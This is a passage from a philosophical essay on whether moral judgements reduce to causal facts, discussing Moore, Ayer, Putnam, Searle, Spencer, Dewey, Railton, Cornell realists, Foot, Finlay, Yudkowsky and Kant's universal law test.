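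The argument depends on our sense that the visitor and her host disagree. Levy thinks the argument fails, and Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for naturalists who make their theory a theory of meaning. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the intuition, and Horgan and Timmons defended it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. One possible debunking explanation is that people can be in conflict without contradicting each other. If the promise concerns both planets, the visitor and her host have to decide whether to break it, whatever each of them means by "right".

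That explanation creates a difficulty for the reductionist. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, imagines a visitor who has learned what is right in our sense and in theirs, but still has to decide which of the two to consult. If each sense of "right" refers to a causal property, she could know everything about both properties and still not have decided.

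### Disagreeing after agreeing on the facts

Many of Moore's successors used an idea from Hume to explain why his question stays open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that nobody sincerely judges a thing good without being at least somewhat moved to pursue it. A person can know a thing's effects without being moved to pursue it, so on this view no list of effects can mean the same as "good". Moore did not give this explanation, and he denied that we always have some such attitude towards what we think good.

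Ayer concluded in *Language, Truth and Logic* that moral judgements as such state nothing. On this view, called emotivism, a man who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole it, and "wrongly" adds only what a tone of horror would. Ayer rejected the utilitarian definition of "right" on much the same grounds as Moore, since one can say without contradiction that it is sometimes wrong to cause the greatest happiness. But he also rejected Moore's appeal to intuition, because people's intuitions conflict and nobody can test which are correct.

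Moore had objected that if "thrift is a virtue" means only "I approve of thrift", people cannot dispute about value. Ayer admitted that on his theory, too, people cannot contradict each other about values, but replied that they never really argue about them. When we seem to, according to Ayer, we are trying to show our opponent that he has mistaken someone's motive or misjudged an act's effects. We hope he will then feel as we do, and he usually does, because he has had much the same upbringing. If he accepts all the facts and still disagrees, we stop arguing and say he has a distorted moral sense.

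The American emotivist C. L. Stevenson accounted for real moral disputes by distinguishing disagreement in belief, in which two beliefs cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, in which two attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree in attitude even if they agree about the food and the prices. Ruth and Daniel can likewise disagree in attitude about the two health policies, since the ministry can afford only one. More facts can end their dispute only if they change what one of them wants. Moore at first conceded that Stevenson's theory had as good a claim to be true as his own, but he soon returned to his old view and said he could not imagine why he had considered giving it up.

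If emotivism is correct, the full reduction is false, because calling an effect good expresses an attitude and makes no claim about causes. The practical reduction need only replace the belief that certain effects are good with an attitude. But continued disagreement is weak evidence for emotivism. Two jurors may agree about every exhibit and every witness and still disagree about whether the defendant did it, and one of them is wrong. Ruth or Daniel could likewise be mistaken about which policy is better, even though the facts they agree on do not require either of them to change their view.

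Ayer challenged doubters to construct an imaginary argument about value that does not reduce to a question of fact or logic. Ross's example of the promise seems to be such an argument, since he stipulated all the facts and still expected it to change people's minds about whether only good results matter. Ayer could reply that the example reminds people of an attitude they already have to promises, and that it would not persuade someone who had never had that attitude. In his view, people can argue about morality only if they already share some values.

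### Words that describe and evaluate

Arguments for the gap usually assume that we can describe the facts without evaluating them. Putnam thought words such as "cruel" cast doubt on this. A mother who hears that her child's teacher is very cruel learns something about how he behaves and also hears a criticism of him. A historian can use the same word to report that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions.

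Defenders of the gap between fact and value often try to split words like "cruel" into a description and an attitude. Putnam attributed to the British philosopher R. M. Hare the suggestion that "cruel" describes an act as causing deep suffering, with the speaker's disapproval as a separate element. Putnam replied that this gets the description wrong. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. Someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam did not think anyone could state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word itself or a synonym. He argued that to apply the word with discernment, a person must share, or at least be able to imagine, the point of view of people who condemn cruelty.

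Hare also discussed a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. The teacher said this was rude, and the boy agreed with a grin. Hare thought the boy was accepting the description but not the criticism. Putnam suggested that the boy might think there is always something wrong with rudeness, but that his classmate had deserved it. That would explain why it is worth saying that rudeness is sometimes right, but not that going to a restaurant is sometimes right.

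Even if Putnam is right that we cannot sort all our words into factual and evaluative ones, purely factual statements may still not settle what is good. In *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, Millgram rejects the distinction but doubts that thick concepts (words like "cruel") can refute it. Hare observed that nobody is obliged to use these words. A jailer can admit that he made a prisoner suffer deeply but deny that this was wrong, and anyone who calls him cruel must then defend an evaluation.

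If, as Putnam argues, we need an evaluative point of view to recognise which acts are cruel, then value-free knowledge of causes is not enough to pick them out. This is a problem for the full reduction. It is also a problem for the practical reduction, which requires the prediction to be separate from the valuation. A doctor who foresees that a blunt answer would be cruel is predicting and evaluating at once. She might separate the two by describing what the patient will feel and think, but on Putnam's view she may not be able to say in those terms what makes the answer cruel.

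Hilary Putnam argued that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between hypotheses. If so, even the judgement that a germ causes a disease depends partly on values. But Putnam distinguished these values from ethical ones, and a preference for simple hypotheses does not help anyone decide whether health is better than illness. Nor does this dependence support reducing moral judgements to causal ones, since it makes causal judgements rest partly on values.

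### An "ought" from a promise

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to cross the gap in five steps:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith.
3. So he undertook an obligation to pay.
4. So he has an obligation to pay.
5. So he ought to pay.

Searle filled in the missing premises. Saying the words counts as promising only under certain conditions, such as that Jones is conscious and is not joking or acting in a play, and these are ordinary matters of fact. To promise is, by definition, to undertake an obligation. The last two steps hold only if other things are equal, since Smith may have released Jones from the promise or something more important may have come up. Searle answered the worry that this proviso is a hidden value judgement by saying that it is satisfied as long as nobody has an actual reason against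 paying. If that reply failed, he was content to conclude that "other things being equal" Jones ought to pay, which is still an "ought".

Sikora (1975) accepted that a promise entails at least a prima facie obligation, but denied that one can establish on purely factual grounds that somebody has promised. For example, an anthropologist studying a practice she does not share may report that, according to the islanders, a man who says certain words ought to pay, without herself believing that he ought to. Searle considered this objection and replied that his argument is about what Jones did and ought to do, not about what people call a promise. He added that the original argument is not invalid just because one can construct a parallel argument about people's opinions.

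Suppose some islanders have a rule that anyone who says "I kneel" to a chief undertakes to serve him for life. We can confirm that a fisherman said the words, meant them and knew the rule, and still doubt that he is obliged to serve. To conclude that he is, we would have to think that the rule binds him. Searle distinguished questions within an institution from questions about it. He thought that asking, within the institution of promising, whether one ought to keep promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. But if the fisherman asks whether he ought to serve, his question does not seem empty, because he wants to know whether he has to answer it from within the institution at all.

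Even if Searle's derivation succeeds, it does not support the causal reduction. He denied that promising is just creating expectations in other people, because a promise commits the speaker in a way that a statement of intention does not. Under the convention, for Jones to say the words is to undertake the obligation, not to cause it. The resulting duty rests on a past promise alone, which the practical reduction rules out, so Searle's success would help Ross against Moore. Effects become relevant when someone asks whether people ought to have an institution of promising at all. To answer that by its effects, they would have to find out what the institution brings about and also decide which of those effects are good.

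## Can the judgement of what is good also be reduced to causal facts?

Anyone who wants to reduce the judgement that health is good to a causal judgement has to say which causal fact it is about. Philosophers have made several proposals, though few intended a complete reduction. Some took an end such as pleasure for granted and used causal inquiry to settle everything else, while others tried to show that causal inquiry can correct our ends too.

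### Spencer and the laws of life

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer complained that every school of ethics neglected causation. People who said that acts are wrong only because God or parliament forbids them wrote as if theft and murder had no bad effects of their own. Utilitarians looked at effects, but only generalised from observing that certain acts tend to bring misery. Spencer compared them to early astronomers, who could predict roughly where a planet would be but could not deduce it from the law of gravitation. He wanted a moral science that would deduce from the laws of life which acts necessarily produce happiness or unhappiness.

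Spencer illustrated the idea with a series of injuries. If someone ties off the main artery of a man's leg, the leg wastes faster than the body can repair it. If others forcibly keep food from him, his whole body wastes in the same way. An employer who pays him in bad coin, or a neighbour who ruins his trade by slander, upsets the same balance between wear and repair less directly. Spencer concluded that slander is wrong for the same reason as starving the man.

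This explains how slander shortens lives, but not why it is bad to shorten them. Spencer saw that someone who thinks life is a misfortune will condemn whatever prolongs it, so he looked for an assumption that pessimists and optimists share. He concluded that both assume life is good if it brings more agreeable than disagreeable feeling, and bad if it does not.

Spencer began by calling conduct good if it achieves the most life for oneself, one's children and one's fellows. But Ross noticed, in *Theories about the Ground of Rightness*, that by Spencer's own postulate, whether an act is right depends on whether it increases pleasure, not on whether it increases life. This makes Spencer's theory utilitarianism, combined with a belief that life and pleasure always increase together. Ross suspected that the same was true of evolutionary ethics in general.

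Spencer's best argument for the postulate was to imagine the effects reversed. If cuts and bruises felt pleasant and made people stronger, or if having his pocket picked filled a man with joy, nobody would count assault and theft as crimes. If nursing always made the sick worse, we would blame nurses. These cases show that we care a great deal about how acts make people feel, but not that we care about nothing else. A man who secretly reads his friend's diary may cause her no pain, but many people would still think he had wronged her. The argument also depends on more than causal facts, because Spencer stipulates the effects and the reader then has to judge whether an act with those effects would be bad.

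Mill had tried to support the same claim about pleasure with a fact of psychology, that people desire nothing else for its own sake. Ross replied that this proves nothing about what is good unless we also assume that the only thing people desire is the only thing desirable. Since "desirable" here means "good", that assumption is itself a judgement of value.

### Dewey and the price of roast pork

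Spencer took happiness as the end and asked what produces it. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that no end is fixed in this way, because we can evaluate an end only together with what it takes to achieve it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he borrowed Charles Lamb's story about people who discover the taste of roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses to get more pork. According to Dewey, their mistake is to value the pork without considering the houses they destroy to get it. Once they consider that loss, they will find another way to cook pigs or want pork less.

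In a passage that McDonald quotes, Dewey measures how strongly someone is attached to an end by the care she takes in obtaining and using the means to it, not by what she says. A man who claims to treasure his garden but never waters it does not treasure it much. Observation can therefore show what people value, but it doesn't show that what they value is good, since a gangster may also take great care over his work.

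Dewey therefore needed a way to distinguish what people desire from what is desirable. He started from impulses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes as having no fixed end. A child's restlessness might become a love of football or a habit of breaking windows. As McDonald describes the theory, people appraise their impulses before turning them into ends, and the desires that survive this appraisal are the ones they should have. Dewey held that people need to make this appraisal when something has gone wrong, such as a conflict between two habits. He thought a proposed end is good in so far as pursuing it would resolve the trouble, so calling it good is a prediction that experience can refute.

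Suppose Nadia wants to become head of her department. She learns that department heads work most weekends, which would stop her visiting her mother on Sundays, so she gives up the ambition. Learning about the promotion's effects changed her end, not just her choice of means. But those effects counted against the promotion only because she cared about her Sunday visits. A colleague who wanted an excuse to avoid her own mother could learn the same facts and want the job more.

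Dewey could reply that Nadia can examine her attachment to the visits in the same way. She might find that they make both women miserable and that she keeps them up only from habit. He was right that causal discoveries can undermine any particular valuation, which is a good reason to distrust a permanent list of things that are good in themselves. Yet at each stage the discoveries matter to Nadia because of something else she cares about. It is also not enough to say that an end is good if it resolves the trouble, since Nadia could end her conflict by taking a drug that made her forget her mother. If she thinks this would be no solution, she is judging what kind of life is worth having, not predicting whether the conflict will stop.

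Eames finds that Dewey's theory does not make clear how the immediate experience of valuing something connects to the thought that follows, or how the conclusions of that thought apply when the person returns to immediate experience. Nadia's inquiry begins with something she cares about, and at the end she has to decide whether she can live with the answer. Dewey's scientific method describes the inquiry better than it describes this beginning or end.

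### What a better-informed self would want

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, proposed a more definite standard in "Moral Realism" (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him feel worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, in this case clear fluids.

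On this theory, a person's good depends on ordinary facts about him, and it can affect his behaviour even if he knows nothing about it. If Lonnie happens to drink something clear and feels better, he will be more likely to want it next time. Railton thought people's wants tend to adjust to their good in this way, though the process is unreliable. If this happens at all, the fact that something was good for a person can help explain why he came to want it.

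Railton extended his account from a person's good to moral rightness. He held, roughly, that an arrangement is right if someone with full information who counted the interests of everyone affected equally would rationally approve of it. He described a kind of feedback here too. A society that disregards the interests of its peasants risks discontent and revolt, which may force it to take more account of them.

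The account of Lonnie's good comes closest of these proposals to a full reduction, because what an informed Lonnie would want is a question of psychology. But the standard may depend on a value judgement. Suppose that a surgeon who vividly pictured every possible complication would become too frightened to want to operate. We would hardly conclude that giving up surgery was good for her. We might say that fear had distorted her judgement, but then we must distinguish reactions to full information that distort judgement from reactions that show what is good for a person.

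The equal weighting raises a greater difficulty. A landowner may agree that the peasants would do better under an impartial system and still ask why he should count their interests equally. The threat of revolt gives him a reason only while the peasants are strong enough to revolt. Railton offered impartiality as part of a definition that would preserve most of what people use moral language for, and he accepted that the definition might revise ordinary usage. He did not claim that anyone could derive impartiality from causes. *Moral Naturalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that he later allowed that questions like Moore's have a "significant critical function", because they help us see what a proposed definition leaves out.

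### Whether wrongness explains anything

Railton explained goodness without using moral words. A group of philosophers associated with Cornell University, including Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon, thought that nobody could do this, but still held that goodness is a natural property. Hung, in *Controversies on Cornell Realism*, describes their view as holding that we can study moral properties empirically, and that these properties consist in non-moral ones without being reducible to them. Similarly, someone might believe that a living body contains only chemicals and yet doubt that anyone could define "healthy" in chemical terms.

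Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that moral facts, unlike physical ones, do not help to explain what we observe. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," the best explanation of what she sees includes a proton. When a man sees youths set fire to a cat and thinks that this is wrong, his upbringing and what he saw explain his thought. Adding that the act really was wrong does not seem to improve the explanation.

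Sturgeon replied by asking what the man would have thought if the act had not been wrong. In that case, the youths would have had to be doing something different, such as cremating a cat that had died of old age, and the man would not have condemned them. So the wrongness of the act seems to make a difference to what he thinks, just as the proton makes a difference to what the physicist sees.

But this test is too easy to pass. Suppose that a stone heavier than the mayor's hat breaks a window. If the stone had not been heavier than the hat, it would have been very light and the window would have survived. Yet we would not say that the window broke because the stone outweighed the hat. The stone's weight explains the breakage, and whether it outweighs the hat just depends on that weight. Harman can likewise say that the cat's pain and the youths' indifference explain the man's reaction, and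 that the wrongness just varies with them. Sturgeon could answer that if wrongness consists in such facts, it explains whatever they explain. That may be true, but the test does not show that wrongness consists in them.

Sturgeon also claimed that we can test moral hypotheses against experience. For example, if Hitler had been an admirable person, he would not have ordered the Final Solution. He did order it, so he was not admirable. The conclusion is true, but the argument assumes that admirable people do not order mass murder, a premise that a convinced Nazi would reject. According to Hung, Cornell realists reply that scientists also need theories to interpret their observations. The argument for the proton, for instance, relies on electromagnetic theory and the conservation of momentum. So the need for a background theory cannot by itself disqualify moral reasoning. But if the background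 theory in the Hitler case contains a moral premise, the test relies on a judgement of value and does not reduce it to something else.

Luis Oliveira and Timothy Perrine, two critics whom Hung discusses, doubt that moral inquiry is enough like science for the comparison to work. They point out that the campaign against slavery did not need a scientific discovery, and they ask what experiment could test John Rawls's theory of justice. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Hung answers that this could be made into a survey, and says he tried it on his students. A survey can measure what students choose, but not whether a society is just because they would choose it. Hung makes a similar distinction, and concludes that the Cornell approach suits moral psychology but that normative ethics still faces the gap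 between "is" and "ought".

Horgan and Timmons used the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment against Boyd's theory that "good" refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boyd has more recently answered that speakers need not know what connects their words to the world. A word may refer to whatever explains how using it contributes to people's successes, even if those people are mistaken about what the successes are.

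Boyd's account then depends on what counts as a success. Slave owners who called obedient slaves "good" may have found that speaking this way helped keep their plantations profitable. If that counts as a success, "good" might have referred to obedience when they used it. If it doesn't, Boyd needs a reason to exclude it, and saying that the success was not worth having would be a value judgement. Boyd also identified goodness with a cluster of things, such as friendship and cooperation, that meet important human needs and tend to support one another. Whether friendship makes people more cooperative is a causal question, but whether these needs are the ones that matter is not obviously a causal question.

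Even if Boyd is right about goodness, moral judgements may not fully reduce to judgements of cause and effect. Hot soup burns people's tongues, but someone who says "the soup is hot" is not saying that one thing causes another. Similarly, goodness might have effects even if judging that something is good is not a causal judgement.

### An "ought" for every end

Another approach connects "ought" with people's ends instead of looking for something that is good whatever anyone wants. The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued for a view of this kind in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). A hypothetical imperative holds only for someone who has a certain end, as "take the early train" holds for someone who wants to arrive by noon. Moral rules seem different because we do not withdraw them when someone says he does not care about them. Foot pointed out that the same is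 true of etiquette. The rule that one should answer a formal invitation in the third person applies even to a guest who thinks etiquette is silly, yet nobody infers that he must have a reason to obey it. So the fact that moral rules apply to people who do not care about them does not show that those people have a reason to obey them.

Foot thought that many people do have such reasons, because they care about justice, liberty and the relief of suffering. They can care about these things for their own sake, and she compared them to volunteers, who may be as devoted to a cause as any conscript. But she did not claim that the judgement "that was unjust" is causal. A woman who wants to relieve a famine has to know which policies will feed people. She may also want to deal honestly with them, but telling the truth is part of being honest, not a cause of it. Foot later abandoned the view that reasons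 to be moral depend on what a person happens to want.

Stephen Finlay's end-relational theory, in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), is closer to a full reduction because it concerns what moral words mean. In Finlay's analysis, something is good for an end if it makes the end more likely. If e is the end and p the thing in question, then p is good for e when

P(e | p) > P(e | not p)

"Ought" has a slightly different analysis. To say that, in order that e, it ought to be that p is to say that

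P(p | e, b) > P(q | e, b) for every relevant alternative q

Here b is the background information. The formula means that p is more likely than any of its alternatives, given that the end comes about. This may seem back to front, since we normally ask how likely an act is to achieve an end, not how likely the act is given that someone achieves it. Finlay chooses this order because he wants a single meaning for "ought" that also covers remarks that are only about what is probable, such as "the train ought to have left by now".

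For example, Maya wants to catch a train, and can take a taxi, take a bus or walk. In the middle columns of the table, she is equally likely to choose each option. In the last column, she walks 80 per cent of the time and takes the taxi and the bus 10 per cent of the time each.

| Option | Chance of catching the train if she takes it | Chance that she took it, given that she caught the train (equal starting chances) | The same, if she usually walks |
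|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Bus | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Walk | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

If the three options start out equally likely, the probability that Maya catches the train is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3, or 0.6. The probability that she takes the taxi and catches the train is 0.3, so the probability that she took the taxi, given that she caught the train, is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. This is higher than for the bus or walking, so the analysis correctly implies that she ought to take the taxi in order to catch the train. But if we include her fondness for walking, she most likely walked, given that she caught the train, and the analysis would imply that she ought to walk. Finlay avoids this by leaving facts about what the agent is disposed to choose out of the background. When those facts are excluded and the options start out equally likely, the act that is most likely given the end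 is always the one that makes the end most likely.

So once we have settled the end and the background, only facts about what leads to what can make it true that Maya ought to take a taxi. But if her end is to save money, the same facts imply that she ought to walk. Both statements are true, and neither settles whether to catch the train or save her money. She can ask which end she ought to pursue, but on Finlay's analysis her question makes sense only in relation to some further end. We also can't defend an end by saying that it is good for itself. That is trivially true of any end that might or might not come about, whether torture or friendship, since any such end is certain given itself and impossible without itself.

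Finlay thinks that we leave the end unstated in moral conversation because we expect others to share it. When they do not, a speaker who says "you ought to keep your promise" shows that she cares about the end and puts pressure on her listener to act accordingly. He can use this to explain a case of R. M. Hare's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A missionary calls people good if they are meek and gentle, and a cannibal calls them good if they are bold and collect many scalps. Both may be speaking the truth relative to their different ends, but they want people to live in incompatible ways.

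If Finlay is right, the full reduction is nearly correct about what moral sentences mean. Ruth and Daniel could each be right about which health policy serves their own end, and only their attitudes would conflict, much as Stevenson thought. But Daniel believes he is saying that an equal distribution is better, not just better for an end he prefers, so he may think the theory fails to capture what he means.

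### Where the chain begins

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also separates causal reasoning from the value it starts with, but he gives a different account of that value. *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a child tied to a railway track. If it is right to flip a switch that stops the train, it is also right to pull a string that flips the switch, and to press a button that pulls the string. Other things being equal, he writes, "value flows backward along arrows of causality". He says that even when he tried to doubt all his moral beliefs, he never thought to doubt this one. The principle holds for theories of duty too. Ross thought that Ted ought to help Ed because he had promised, but Ross would have agreed that Ted ought therefore to set out for Ed's farm.

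A planner can work forward from the available acts to what each could lead to, and backward from the child's survival to what would bring it about, then to what would bring that about. When the two searches meet, she knows what to do. But the backward search has to begin with something worth achieving. Yudkowsky imagines a man who says that you should give him your wallet because then he will have your money, and he should have your money. If you do not question the last claim, you have fallen for what Yudkowsky calls "a moral mugging". Naming a further effect only postpones the question of what is worth achieving. Even if the chain of effects went on for ever, one could still ask what made it better than another endless chain.

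Yudkowsky proposes that "right" stands for an enormous computation that nobody can write down. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else, including whatever arguments would change the speaker's mind. He compares rightness to the remainder when we divide a number by five. A creature that perceived remainders automatically might see that a group of 17 apples is "2-ish" without knowing how. It would be perceiving something true about the apples, although no apple has a remainder attached to it.

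The computation is also fixed. If someone gave Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would not become right, because what he now calls "right" does not depend on what the pill would make him want. His view is therefore more stable than "good means what I approve of", which would make the rightness of killing change with his tastes.

Many of the questions in the computation are causal, such as whether pressing the button saves the child. But the judgement that survival is good is not about the effects of survival. According to Yudkowsky, asking why happiness is good is rather like asking why 4 = 4, since happiness is already one of the things "good" stands for. If so, he has reduced the judgement to a logical truth, not a causal one. Evolution caused people to value happiness and fairness, but he denies that this is why they should value them, and rejects any general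 rule that we should do what evolution programmed us to do.

Yudkowsky answers Moore's question of whether what fits the computation is really right by saying that the two expressions pick out the same thing, though nobody can see this by inspecting them. This reply is less convincing between people than for one person, because two people whose computations differ mean different things by "right", as on Moral Twin Earth. Yudkowsky hopes that human beings are similar enough for this to be rare, and that much present disagreement would disappear if everyone knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He does not expect the same of all possible minds, since our moral arguments would not move a mind that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible.

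### Someone who does not care

Suppose Victor owns a factory whose waste will poison a village downstream. He knows that people will fall ill, that any informed and impartial person would disapprove, and that he ought to treat the waste to keep the villagers healthy. But he does not care about the villagers, and asks what reason he has to spend the money. Many people would say that he has a reason to treat the waste, whatever he happens to care about. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie complained that naturalism leaves out this "categorical quality of moral requirements".

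The best reply begins by separating whether Victor is doing wrong from whether he has a reason to stop, which the objection conflates. Foot could call him callous and unjust without claiming that he is irrational, and Railton accepted that a moral requirement need not give everyone a reason to comply. The rest of us can still have excellent reasons to stop him. Telling Victor that suffering is bad in itself, and that this fact does not depend on causes, will not make him easier to persuade, because he may believe it and remain as indifferent as before. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a great light in the sky announced the true morality, each person would still have to decide whether to follow it.

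But Mackie's complaint does not depend on persuading Victor. Someone who ignores overwhelming evidence that his brakes are faulty has a reason to believe that they are, even if he doesn't bother to think about it. Similarly, Victor might have a reason to treat the waste. Someone who denies this has to explain why reasons for action depend on what a person wants when reasons for belief apparently do not. One explanation is that an action needs an aim, and we cannot say what would serve Victor's aims until we know what they are. In *Reconsidering the Nature of Moral Reality*, Clarke (2019) defends a theory that ties morality to people's goals and rejects reasons that are independent of them. He responds to the opposing arguments partly by claiming that the intuitions behind them are unreliable.

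That answer may be correct, but it requires us to distrust a firm conviction, since few people can look at the poisoned village and sincerely think that the owner has no reason to stop. It also supports the full reduction less than it may appear to. If a neighbour of Victor's cares about the village, her concern is a psychological fact, and a reductionist can include it among the facts that give her a reason. But when she judges that it is bad for the villagers to fall ill, she is thinking about them, not predicting what will satisfy her own concern. Kant would have added that if she ought to help them, she ought to do so even on a day when she feels no concern.

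## Why did Kant deny that a good will is judged by what it brings about?

Kant thought that rules for getting what one wants belong to a different subject from morality, and he explained why in the introduction to his *Critique of Judgement* (1790).

### Two senses of "practical"

Kant complained that philosophers had used the word "practical" for two kinds of rule. Technically practical rules are instructions for producing an effect. Morally practical rules are based on the concept of freedom, which for Kant meant roughly the will's power to act on a law of reason regardless of its natural desires. He regarded technical rules as mere corollaries of natural science. A farmer who already knows that clover enriches the soil learns little from the rule "to enrich your soil, sow clover". Kant therefore excluded farming from moral philosophy, along with housekeeping, statesmanship, the art of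 conversation and even the general theory of how to be happy.

The rules of the arts that work on people are as technical as the farmer's. A minister who learns how to win over voters treats their wills as natural causes that respond to natural motives.

It follows that if ethics only told us how to produce results, it would be applied natural science, much as bridge-building is applied physics. This would not have troubled Spencer, who wanted to deduce the rules of conduct from the laws of life. Moore would have replied that his own theory also needs a judgement of what is good in itself. So the distinction refutes neither of them. Rejecting both theories requires an argument that moral requirements do not start from the value of results. Kant had offered one five years earlier, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*.

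### A will that achieves nothing

Kant began that book by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence and courage are usually worth having, but they do harm when the will directing them is bad, and a villain's self-control makes him both more dangerous and more repulsive. A good will is good because of its willing, not because of what it accomplishes. Even if bad luck prevented it from achieving anything, it would still "shine like a jewel", and its usefulness would add no more to its worth than a setting adds to the worth of a jewel.

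For Kant, having a good will involves doing everything in one's power, not just wishing for a good result. Suppose two women throw ropes to two drowning children, and one rope breaks because of a flaw nobody could have seen. The woman whose rope broke saved nobody, but few people would think less of her for it. People would think less of her if she had only stood on the bank and hoped for the best.

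Kant admitted that the idea might seem strange, and he tested it by asking what reason is for. If nature had wanted us only to be happy, he argued, it would have done better to give us reliable instincts, since people who devote their reason to enjoying life often end up less content. He concluded that reason must have another purpose, which is to produce a good will. The argument assumes that nature gives each faculty the purpose it is best fitted for, which few people who accept Darwin's theory will grant.

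His better argument is that the effects of a good act, such as other people's happiness, could have come from other causes, so they cannot be what gives the act its moral worth. If a landslide diverts a flood and saves a village, the villagers are as safe as if an engineer had stayed at the sluice all night. We would admire the engineer but not the landslide, so we must be admiring something more than the village's survival.

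But the worth of a person's will might still depend on what she tends to bring about. In Kant's example, a prudent shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else. He does what duty requires, but only because a reputation for fairness is good for business, and Kant denied that his conduct has moral worth. One could still explain this in terms of effects, because the shopkeeper would presumably start cheating children if it became profitable, while an honest man would not. This is a causal difference between them, even if both treat every customer fairly all their lives. The example therefore shows that the worth of a will does not depend on its actual results, but not that it is independent of every causal fact about the person.

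Kant also compared a man who enjoys making others happy with one who helps them from duty alone, when his own grief has left him unable to feel for them. He thought that the first man deserves praise and encouragement but that only the second man's act has moral worth. A consequentialist could agree with him, because the comparison is about how much credit the men deserve and leaves open whether helping people is right because of its effects. To settle that, Kant had to show that duty itself does not depend on an end.

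### Willing the end and willing the means

Kant remarked that the precepts a doctor follows to cure a man and those a poisoner follows to kill him are of equal worth insofar as each set achieves its purpose. He called such precepts hypothetical imperatives. Unlike Moore's "good as a means", they do not require the end to be good.

Kant thought it easy to explain why such imperatives bind us. Whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in her power, in so far as she is rational. He called this principle analytic, meaning that its truth depends only on what its concepts contain. In his example from geometry, people have to learn that a sure method of bisecting a line requires drawing two arcs from its ends, and this claim is not analytic. But a student who knows it and fully wills to bisect the line already wills to draw the arcs.

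In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Christine Korsgaard (1985) explains the connection by distinguishing willing from wishing. On her account, to will something is to regard oneself as the cause that will bring it about, and a cause works through means. A student who claims to be bisecting the line but sees no reason to pick up her compasses is acting as if she both willed the end and did not will it.

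Kant held that everyone has happiness as an end, but that nobody can say exactly what would make her happy. Wealth may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be a long misery. To be certain, she would need to know everything, because the series of consequences is infinite. Moore used much the same fact to conclude that nobody can know her duty. Kant concluded only that guidance about happiness can be advice but not a command. He thought that even someone with no experience of the world can tell that a lying promise is wrong, which would be impossible if its wrongness depended on an infinite series of effects.

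A person can escape any hypothetical imperative by giving up its end. Foot later accepted something similar about people's reasons to be moral, but Kant held that a moral law must be a categorical imperative, which applies whatever ends a person has. He called it a synthetic a priori proposition. It is synthetic because we cannot derive it from something the person already wills, as we derived drawing the arcs from willing to bisect the line. It is a priori because experience cannot establish it. When a woman keeps a difficult promise, for example, we can never rule out that she was secretly afraid of disgrace.

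Kant claimed to have shown only that if there is such a thing as duty, it consists of categorical imperatives. He left the question of whether there are any categorical imperatives to the last part of the book. Someone who thinks that all requirements depend on ends can accept this claim and conclude that duty, in Kant's sense, is an illusion.

### The lying promise

Kant thought that we can work out what a categorical imperative must require from the concept alone. It cannot require people to pursue some particular thing they want, so it can require only that their principles be fit to serve as laws for everyone. In his formulation, one must act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and for this test of universal law to work, the maxim has to include her purpose as well as what she does.

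Suppose that Anton needs money, and can get a loan only by promising to repay it, which he knows he will never do. The test has three steps:

1. Anton states his maxim: "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know that I never will."
2. He imagines a world in which everyone who needs money acts on this maxim, as if by a law of nature.
3. He asks whether he can will that world while also willing to act on the maxim himself.

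According to Kant, he cannot, because nobody in that world would believe such promises. Lenders would laugh at them. The law would make impossible both the promise and Anton's purpose in making it.

This is different from asking whether the lie is prudent. Anton may lose more in credit than he gains in cash, and Kant agreed that a cautious man might for that reason make it a rule never to lie. But to apply the rule, such a man has to work out the probable effects of each lie, and he will sometimes find that lying would benefit him.

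Anton's maxim leads to what commentators call a contradiction in conception, because we cannot coherently think of it as a universal law. Other maxims lead only to a contradiction in the will. Kant's example is a prosperous man who harms nobody but sees no reason to help people in trouble. We can conceive of a world of such people, and Kant even thought it might go better than one in which everybody talks about sympathy and cheats when he can. But the man cannot will such a world, because he will sometimes need help himself, and his own law would leave him no hope of getting it. Kant linked the first kind of contradiction to strict duties, such as the duty not to make lying promises, and the second to wider duties, such as helping others, which leave more room for choice.

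Kant added that people who break a duty do not want everyone to follow their example. Anton wants an exception for himself, but he wants other borrowers to go on keeping their promises, because otherwise nobody would lend to him.

### Two charges against the test

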